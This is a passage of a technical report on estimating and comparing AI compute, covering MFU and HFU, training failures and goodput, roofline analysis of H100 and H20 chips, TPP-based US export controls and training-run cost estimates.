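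HFU can also hide a large loss of speed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) compares full recomputation with a selective version that repeats only part of the attention calculation, where the results take a lot of memory but little arithmetic. (The selective version came with a second memory-saving change, which made it slightly faster still.) For a model with 530 billion parameters, the timings were:

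| Method | Time per batch | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 49.05 s | about 43% | about 58% |
| Selective recomputation | 37.83 s | 56.0% | 57.0% |

The first row's percentages follow from the timings and the extra forward pass. The two methods look equally good by HFU, but one takes 30% longer to do the same training.

Recomputation is still common because memory is scarce. In Tao and colleagues' tests, recomputing every block of the model cut peak memory use by about a quarter and reduced throughput by about a fifth. MFU is the better choice for estimating total training compute, and it fits the Commission's guidelines, which don't require developers to count recomputation. Meta trained Llama 3 on 8,192-token texts without recomputation, so MFU and HFU should be nearly equal for most of the run.

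### Busy time

NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports GPU utilisation as the percentage of a short sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. A program that uses a small part of the chip counts the same as one that uses all of it.

A chip can therefore show close to 100% while doing little arithmetic. It may be waiting for data from memory or exchanging data with other chips, and both count as running a program. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory speed limits the work, the monitoring figure may stay high while MFU drops. Meta's engineers describe a more extreme case, in which a failed link between chips often caused programs to stall halfway through reading or writing data, without a clear error message. The monitoring tool would still count a stalled program as running, so the chip would look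 fully used.

If a run has an MFU of 40% and the monitoring tool shows 95%, using the tool's figure makes the compute estimate about 2.4 times the correct value. The tool is better suited to finding idle chips.

Some published calculations fall between the two measures. The software in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU on Google's chips by dividing the model's operations by the time the chips spent carrying them out, which leaves out idle time. A chip that works at 60% of its peak for 70% of the day has an ordinary MFU of 42%, but this calculation gives 60%. The 60% figure is legitimate, but in the formula it would have to be multiplied by the active seconds rather than the length of the run.

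### Utilisation in recent training reports

Erben and colleagues put typical MFU for language models between 20% and 60%. Recent mixture-of-experts models are often near the bottom of that range or below it. All percentages in this table are relative to a dense 16-bit peak.

| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192-token texts | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192-token texts | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
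| Llama 3.1 405B, 131,072-token texts | 16,384 H100s | 38% |
| Beam, pretraining at steady speed | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, pretraining average including slow restarts | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |
| Beam, later training at 32,000 tokens | not given | 13.7% |
| Beam, later training at 512,000 tokens | not given | 7.7% |
| Olmo-core, speed test with 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300s | about 38% |

The Olmo-core figure comes from a test of training software at the Allen Institute for AI, where Tao and colleagues measured 858 trillion useful operations per second per chip. That is 38% of 2,250 trillion, the peak that Reflection AI uses for its own chips of the same generation. But the test used 8-bit arithmetic, and the same speed is about 19% of an 8-bit peak.

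Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on each token. Tao and colleagues explain that such models have low utilisation because the useful arithmetic depends on the active parameters, while storing the model, updating its parameters and synchronising copies across chips depend much more on the total. In their early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the arithmetic per token hardly changed.

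Beam's fall to 7.7% on very long texts is probably due in part to the counting rule. Reflection AI leaves out attention, which it estimates at only about 2% of the work in pretraining. At 512,000 tokens, attention could be a much larger share of the work, but the utilisation figure still excludes it. Reflection AI warns that differences between these rows may not reflect differences in efficiency.

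### Restarts, failures and idle chips

A large training job usually runs in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop thousands of others. During 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 were not. That is about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned interruptions and GPU memory another 72. (Meta's paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%. With the same correction, GPU problems of all kinds account for 64% and not the printed 58.7%.)

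Other jobs show roughly how failures increase with the number of chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, covers Meta's older OPT-175B, and *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through failures, gives the failure rate for a Meta job on 1,024 chips.

| Job | Chips | Interruptions | Chip-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
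| OPT-175B | 992 | over 40 in two weeks | under 350 |
| Meta job in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | one every 7.9 hours | 340 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 1,900 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | 1,300 |

The sources don't all define interruptions the same way, so small differences in the last column mean little. At Llama 3's rate of unplanned interruptions, a job on 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes, which matches the figure Erben and colleagues give for that scale.

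The time lost to failures varies a great deal. The survey reports that handling failures took 56% of the total time for OPT-175B. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time for Llama 3 on useful training. If that held over the 54 days, Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

Reflection AI's unusually detailed account of Beam uses the term "goodput" for the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that remain in the final model's history. This excludes steps that the developer had to redo after returning to an earlier saved copy. Goodput for the whole run was 77.0%. Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and most of the remaining loss came from failures and repeated work. In the final fifth of the training steps, after software repairs, goodput reached 92.3%.

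Restarts also slow training in a way that goodput doesn't measure. The median time from a failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, but the job then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow periods reduce Beam's average MFU from 21% to 18%.

An outsider who takes the headline MFU and the length of the run will therefore overestimate Beam's compute. The parameter method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. The hardware method gives:

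| Assumption | Estimate | Above the parameter method |
|---|---|---|
| 21.9 days at 21% | 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64% |
| 21.9 days at 18% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 41% |
| 77% of 21.9 days at 18% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8% |

The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure. The first estimate is outside that margin, and the second is only just within it. The remaining 8% could come from rounding, attention or a slightly different parameter count.

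### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At their full dense 16-bit rate, the chips would perform 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The parameter method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 35% utilisation, below the 38–43% MFU that Meta reports. Assuming 40% utilisation instead gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the parameter method.

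Attention explains part of the gap. The more detailed count that includes it, 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, raises the implied utilisation to 37%. Meta's reported MFU probably includes attention too. If it didn't, the reported 380 trillion operations per second on 131,072-token texts would leave out attention work worth up to 67% more, and the chips would have been running at up to about 630 trillion. Meta reports 400 trillion on short texts, and it is hard to see why the chips would run so much faster on long ones.

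Lost time can explain the rest, because Meta's MFU figures cover only the time the job was running, while the chip-hours may also include time when it wasn't. At 400 trillion operations per second, 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 28.2 million chip-hours, or 91% of the total. That fits Meta's statement that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

The fit may be partly luck. If the 15.6 trillion tokens exclude the long-context stage, the total is about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and useful training would fill 97% of the hours. That is also "more than 90%", and it agrees better with an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues that chip failures reduced the Llama 3 run's utilisation by only about 1%. The hours might also include some post-training. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, but under each of them the two methods give similar results.

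### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links between chips but the same peak rates for the arithmetic used in training. The parameter method gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the pretraining run.

DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers and kept some operations, including the attention calculation, at higher precision. The implied utilisation depends on the peak one chooses:

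| Operations counted | Against the 16-bit peak | Against the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 35% | 17% |
| The same plus attention | 39% | 20% |

Every cell describes the same chips doing the same work in the same hours. Neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is quite right for a run that mixes formats. If attention ran at the 16-bit rate and everything else at the 8-bit rate, the chips would have needed at least 22% of the time they took, which is perhaps the fairest estimate of how close the run came to its maximum speed.

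For Llama 3.1, the two methods disagreed by 16% at an assumed 40% utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3, the same assumption gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 16-bit peak, about 15% above the parameter method's estimate, but 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 8-bit peak, 2.3 times that estimate. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree within a factor of two even when an analyst has to guess some of the inputs, but for DeepSeek-V3 the choice of number format alone can push the difference beyond that range.

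The familiar utilisation range of 30% to 50% comes largely from 16-bit training, so it belongs with the 16-bit peak, even when a run used 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst who uses the 8-bit peak needs a lower utilisation. Combining that peak with 60%, the top of Erben and colleagues' range, would put the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the AI Act's threshold.

### What a high or low MFU shows

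MFU works well for comparing two ways of training the same model on the same chips. Reflection AI found that one small routine was occupying parts of the chip needed for communication with other chips. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%, which corresponds to a rise in MFU of about 11%.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* reports an MFU of 41.5% for a model with 22 billion parameters and 56.3% for one with a trillion, using the same software and type of chip. Larger matrices generally make better use of a chip, so a team that trains a small model may get a lower MFU without having done anything wrong.

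A setup with a lower MFU can also be the better choice. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch size the same, so each group of chips had less to do and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. The job still ran about 1.9 times as fast. A dense model with Beam's 501 billion parameters might reach twice Beam's MFU, but it would need 21 times the arithmetic for each token, so training on the same data would take over ten times as long.

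A high MFU is not evidence that the computation was useful. Training steps can run at full speed even if the developer later discards them after a crash or abandons the entire run. Tao and colleagues point out that padding, which fills out short sequences, takes as much compute to process as real text, although the model learns nothing from it directly. The same is true of the prompts in some kinds of fine-tuning. An MFU based on every processed token includes all of this as useful work. MFU also does not measure the quality of the data or the finished model, so training on random characters would give about the same MFU as training on good text.

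## Comparing hardware: memory, networks and number formats

Analysts usually compare AI chips by their peak FLOP/s. This works reasonably well for training, where chips spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. It can misrank chips for generating text, where speed depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory. NVIDIA's H20, designed for sale in China under US export rules, has about a seventh of the H100's peak 16-bit FLOP/s, but it can generate text about 19% faster for a single user.

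### The roofline model

A chip holds a model's parameters in memory outside its arithmetic units and has to fetch them before it can use them. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model of how this limits speed. They define a program's operational intensity as the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Two limits then apply, and the lower one sets the maximum speed:

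attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the memory limit is a slope that rises to the flat line of the peak rate, forming the shape of a roof. The two lines meet at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth. A program above that intensity is compute-bound, while one below it is memory-bound and does not speed up with faster arithmetic.

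One example compares two generations of AMD's Opteron processor. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak rate but the same peak memory bandwidth, so the ridge point rose from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program that performs 1 operation per byte would gain almost nothing from the new processor.

Differences in memory bandwidth can reverse a ranking based on peak speed. Of the four computers Williams and colleagues studied, an Intel Xeon system had the highest peak, at 75 billion operations per second, while an IBM Cell system had a peak of 29 billion. On a standard memory test, the Xeon system moved 5.9 billion bytes per second and the Cell system moved 47 billion. Multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector takes at most 0.25 operations per byte. At that intensity, the roofline limit is 1.5 billion operations per second for the Xeon and 11.8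 billion for the Cell.

The Xeon's specified bandwidth for reading alone was 21.3 billion bytes per second, far more than was measured in the test. Makers' bandwidth figures, like their peak rates, are therefore upper limits, and so are the speeds calculated from them below.

NVIDIA gives the H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. Its ridge point for 16-bit work is

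989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 295 operations per byte

Training has an intensity well above the ridge point. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. At two bytes per number, the chip must move at least 6n² bytes for the two inputs and the result, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. With n at 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5,500. Even matrices with 900 rows are just above the ridge point.

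The roofline is still used for AI chips. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) surveys recent designs and tells chip designers to know their rooflines. *The Roofline Model*, Williams's slides on scientific programs for GPUs, warns that operations per second alone "may not be particularly insightful".

### Generating text

A language model generates one token at a time, and the chip must read all the active parameters from memory for each one. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token. With a single user, the chip therefore performs about one operation per byte read. It would need 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so it runs at about 0.3% of that peak.

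Llama 3.1 8B has 16 gigabytes of parameters in 16-bit form. To generate each token for a single user, an H100 has to read all of them, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, though it could do the arithmetic in 0.016 milliseconds. The reading time limits the H100 to about 209 tokens per second for that user, however fast its arithmetic is.

Batching raises the intensity. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the next token of every user in the batch, so a batch of 32 users gives 32 operations per byte. For short texts the limits are:

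| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 6,700 | 11% |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 61,800 | 100% |
| 590 | 9.5 ms | 61,800 | 100% |

Each extra user adds almost no delay up to about 295 users, after which everyone waits longer. In a lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, uses the same two limits and concludes that the cost of serving a model can be a thousand times higher without batching.

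Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because different users' tokens go to different experts. For a large batch, the chips must read nearly all the parameters, but each token uses only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it needs about 5,350 users per batch to reach the ridge point of an H100.

Batching helps less with longer texts. Attention layers use the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the chip stores in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Users can share the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131,000 bytes per token, or 1.07 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. After loading the model, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for 59 caches of that size. Generating one token for each user requires reading the parameters and all 59 caches, which takes 23.7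 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces about 2,490 tokens per second in total and runs at 5% of its peak.

More memory would hardly help, because each added user adds about 19 operations per byte of cache. At this text length, that keeps the H100 below 6.5% of its peak however many users it serves. A low MFU during generation is therefore not a sign of poor engineering.

When reading a user's prompt, by contrast, the model can process all the tokens together, as it does in training, so a long prompt is compute-bound.

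### The H100 and the H20

The H20 has a peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second and 96 gigabytes of memory. Its ridge point is only 37 operations per byte. The table applies the roofline to Llama 3.1 8B on one chip of each type.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,600 tokens/s | 3,100 tokens/s |
| Reading a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 0.15 s | 1.0 s |
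| Generating, one user, short text | 209 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s |
| Generating, 300 users, short texts | 61,800 tokens/s | 9,250 tokens/s |
| Generating, memory full of 8,192-token texts | 2,490 tokens/s | 3,100 tokens/s |

For training, a developer would need 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s. The real ratio may be a little smaller, since a chip with a low ridge point is easier to keep busy. For generation with short texts, the H20 is faster than the H100 up to about 44 users, but becomes much slower as batches grow beyond that. With long texts, the H20 is about 25% faster because it reads memory faster and can fit 74 users in memory, compared with 59 for the H100.

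The right ratio between the two chips depends on the workload. The H100 would be better for a service that reads long documents and writes short answers, while the H20 might be better for one that writes long answers. The difference also matters in training, where a developer could use H20s to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning and other chips to update the model.

### Networks between chips

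The roofline can also describe a network, with bytes sent between chips in place of bytes read from memory. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with network links of 400 gigabits (50 billion bytes) per second. At its full 16-bit rate, a chip performs about 19,800 operations in the time it takes to send one byte. If it has fewer operations to perform per byte sent, the network limits its speed.

Large runs use data parallelism, in which many copies of the model each process part of the batch. The copies must combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. With the usual method, each copy sends about twice the size of its gradients, which at 16 bits comes to four bytes per parameter. Each copy also performs six operations per parameter for each token it processes, or 1.5 operations per byte sent. A copy therefore needs about 13,200 tokens per batch to keep its chips busy.

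A batch of 16 million tokens is enough for about 1,200 copies of the model. With more copies, the chips would start to wait for the network. Meta used 16,384 chips, so one copy per chip would have been too many, and a 405-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on one chip anyway. Meta spread each copy over 128 chips, which left 128 copies with about 130,000 tokens each, ten times the minimum.

Chips that share a copy of a model have to exchange intermediate results throughout every step. Meta kept the heaviest of this traffic inside servers of eight chips, where NVIDIA's links carry up to 900 billion bytes per second per chip, counting both directions.

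Adding chips without enlarging the batch leaves fewer tokens for each copy of the model. Developers can enlarge the batch, but past a certain size the model learns less from each token. A cluster's total FLOP/s therefore overstates what it can contribute to one training run, usually by more as the cluster grows. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips in different cities have the same total as one cluster of 100,000, but it would be hard to train a single model as fast across them.

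US Executive Order 14110 took some account of this. Its reporting requirement for large clusters applied only to those with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits go to a number's sign, exponent and digits. A 64-bit number (FP64) has about 16 significant decimal digits. The usual 4-bit format (FP4) can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so a chip would have to round 2.3 to 2. Developers compensate by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

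Multiplying two numbers counts as one FLOP whether they are in FP4 or FP64, but the FP64 multiplication needs a much larger circuit. A simple multiplier combines every significand bit of one number with every significand bit of the other, which takes 2,809 one-bit products for FP64 (53 × 53) and four for FP4 (2 × 2). A chip designer can therefore fit far more FP4 multipliers into the same area, so the peak FLOP rate rises as the format shrinks.

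Cadence, which makes chip-design software, points out that a figure in trillions of operations per second depends heavily on what the operation is, since AI chips may work with 8-bit, 4-bit or even 2-bit numbers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s shows how much:

| Format | Peak of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.67 exaFLOP/s |
| 16-bit | 9.9 exaFLOP/s |
| 8-bit | 19.8 exaFLOP/s |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 39.6 exaFLOP/s |

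An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The rows can't be added together, because the same chips would have to do all the work at once.

Adding different chips' best figures is just as misleading. NVIDIA's B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second and a 4-bit peak of about 13,500 trillion. If a company with 100 H100s and 100 B300s adds the H100s' 16-bit rate to the B300s' 4-bit rate, the B300s appear to provide 93% of its capacity. If it uses the 16-bit rate for both, they provide 69%.

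The executive order didn't specify a number format for its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster would have reached that threshold with 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. With B300s, it would have taken 44,400 chips at 16 bits or 7,400 at 4 bits.

A hardware comparison should use the number format in which the work will run. The largest training runs have mostly used 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 4-bit training is more recent. Many scientific simulations still need 64-bit numbers.

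### Total Processing Performance

US export officials have tried several ways to combine speed and number format into one figure. A 1988 report from NIST, the US standards agency, examines the Processing Data Rate, which roughly counted the bits processed per second. A later measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, also counted operations on short numbers. The government replaced it in 2006, by which time, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it no longer distinguished adequately between ordinary computers built from cheap processors and specialised high-performance machines.

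The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. This suited weapons simulation, but it leaves out nearly all the arithmetic in AI. For AI chips, officials went back to counting bits in a rule of October 2022, which multiplied trillions of operations per second by bit length. Companies complained that the calculation was unclear, partly because it depended on the meaning of "operations". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP), with objective criteria for calculating it.

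TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length. Since a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, this is the same as

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The maker uses whichever format gives the highest result, without sparsity.

- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit rate gives the same answer, 1,979 × 8.
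- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368.

Unlike plain FLOP/s, TPP doesn't double when a maker quotes the 8-bit rate, because halving the bits cancels the gain. But the method assumes that an operation's value is proportional to its bit length, which is only a convention. The TPP figures below, except the H20's, come from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
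|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,919 | 6.0 TB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s |
| B300 | 2,250 | 54,000 | 8.0 TB/s |

The B300 has 50% more TPP than the B200 because NVIDIA raised the 4-bit rate, which determines the B300's TPP, without raising the other rates. The 16-bit peaks are equal, so a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic would not benefit from the increase. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads memory 43% faster and would generate text about that much faster when memory bandwidth is the limit.

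### Export criteria from 2022 to early 2026

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 billion bytes per second with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 billion bytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and the H800, whose slower links kept them outside the rule.

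The 2023 rule removed the test for links, so the H800 needed a licence. (One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's replies to comments states that it kept that test, but the revised definition of a controlled chip doesn't include it.) The Bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could assemble the same capacity from many smaller chips that each stayed under the TPP limit. For chips sold for data centres, the main limits became:

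- a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92;
- in a less strict tier, a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 falls just under these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400. Based on the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The news article *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* puts its processing power only 28% below the H100's, which can't be right for peak arithmetic. A 28% reduction would give the H20 a TPP of about 11,400, more than twice the limit that NVIDIA designed it to satisfy.

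None of these criteria covered memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could increase it. Officials closed this gap in stages. In December 2024 they placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, as a component (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). A few months later, the government allowed sales to resume under licence.

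The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a published limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026. Officials normally refuse licences to export advanced chips to China, but under this rule they consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM (main memory) bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the policy research institute IAPS, links TPP to faster and cheaper training, and bandwidth to larger models, more efficient use of chips and mixture-of-experts designs.

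The H200 passes both tests comfortably. AMD's MI325X is within 0.4% of the TPP limit, so its exact peak rate matters. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives it a TPP of 20,800, slightly below the table's figure, because Introl rounds the peak rate to 1,300 trillion. An independent US laboratory must check the exporter's figures before shipment, including those for interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, which the rule does not limit. The rule also limits how many chips China can buy, by capping an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what it ships to US customers.

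### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this using aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the relevant chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

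Linked data centres count as one, and National Law Review notes that a digital link is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether operators must add together the access they give to separate restricted customers. A data centre with two Chinese customers, each using 400 H100s, would be over the limit if their access is added together and well under it if each customer is counted separately.

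Aggregate TPP also measures capacity at a given moment, with no limit on how long a customer uses it. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without pushing a data centre over the threshold. At 40% utilisation for a year, these would perform

757 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.40 × (31.5 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule slows such a run but doesn't prevent it.

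The total doesn't account for bandwidth either, although the January rule had just made bandwidth a criterion for single chips. Up to 5,067 H20s stay within 12 million TPP, and together they have eight times the memory bandwidth of 757 H100s. The H20s might not count towards the total at all, since their TPP and density are both below the limits that define a controlled chip.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, recipients with US headquarters are largely exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include each product's name, quantity and TPP. Officials would have to use the name to look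 up each product's memory bandwidth.

### National and company totals

The simplest measure of a country's or company's computing capacity is a total in exaFLOP/s, which reflects the overall scale of the hardware if every chip is rated in the same number format. In 2023, Chinese officials set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s of national computing capacity by 2025. Depending on the format, 300 exaFLOP/s could mean 152,000 H100s at 8 bits, 303,000 at 16 bits or 4.5 million using the H100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

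The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by the speed each achieves when solving a large system of linear equations to 64-bit accuracy, which avoids both the problem of formats and the use of theoretical peaks. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored 1.74 exaFLOP/s in November 2024. The 10,000 H100s above have a 16-bit peak more than five times that score, but their 64-bit peak is less than half of it.

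The TOP500's 64-bit test is a poor measure of AI performance. NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit rate to little more than 1 trillion operations per second, about a fiftieth of the H100's, so a 64-bit ranking would put its newer AI chip far behind the older one. The test also consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which don't strain memory. On HPCG, a companion test that does strain memory, El Capitan achieved about 1% of its main score. Participation is voluntary, and most AI companies don't submit their clusters, so adding up a country's TOP500 entries can miss much of its AI hardware.

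Epoch AI and others often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak rate as a given set of chips. At either 16 or 8 bits, an A100 is about 0.32 of an H100 and a B300 about 2.3. The unit is good for adding up several generations of chips and comparing their potential for training, and readers can picture it more easily than an exaFLOP/s. Converting by TPP would make a B300 worth 3.4 H100s, so writers need to state the basis here too.

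A total in H100-equivalents doesn't show the balance between arithmetic and memory. A fleet of 100,000 H20s counts as 15,000 H100s, which is about right for training, but it has the memory bandwidth of 119,000 H100s. An analyst who uses the lower number to estimate a Chinese company's capacity to serve chatbots could underestimate it by a factor of eight. The total also leaves out how the chips are connected and how many are idle.

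The US government has also used TPP to set allocations for whole countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. That is about 49,900 H100s or 14,600 B300s. A country that used its allocation on B300s would have had a third less 16-bit capacity than one that bought H100s. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

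All these totals also depend on whose chips they include. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports data from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggesting that rented access abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If so, a count of the chips inside China at the end of 2026 would need to rise by a third to cover what Chinese companies can use. A count for Malaysia or Singapore might include some of the same rented chips, so adding the national totals would count them twice.

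## Planning time, electricity and cost from an operation count

A developer planning a training run needs to know how many chips to reserve and for how long, how much power the site must supply, and what the run will cost. An operation count gives a first estimate of each. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

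With 50,000 chips, that takes about 58 days.

To estimate electricity use, the developer also needs the power drawn per chip, including its share of everything else on the site, such as processors, network equipment and cooling. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site draws 70 megawatts (MW) and the run uses 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Each 0.1 kilowatt of error in that assumption changes these results by 5 MW and 7 GWh.

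EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour for mid-October 2026. The figure comes from an index of transactions at neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 50,000 H100s | Electricity | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | 78 | 131 GWh | $257 million |
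| 40% | 70 million | 58 | 98 GWh | $192 million |
| 50% | 56 million | 47 | 79 GWh | $154 million |

The electricity column assumes the same power draw at every utilisation. Chips that spend more time waiting probably draw somewhat less power, so the real differences in electricity use should be smaller.

Rent normally includes electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 98 GWh would cost about $8 million, or 4% of the rent. Finding a site that can supply 70 MW is likely to be harder than paying for the energy.

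### Which inputs matter most

For time and energy, utilisation is the largest uncertainty in the table. For cost, the price of a chip-hour is worse.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that surveys more than 100 providers and buyers, tracks prices for one-year H100 contracts. A Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), gives prices from the trading platform Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the on-demand price at the neocloud Nebius, from a customer notice that users shared online. Here is the same plan of 70 million chip-hours at each price:

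| H100 price | Per chip-hour | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |
| Ornn, early August 2026 | $2.69 | $189 million |
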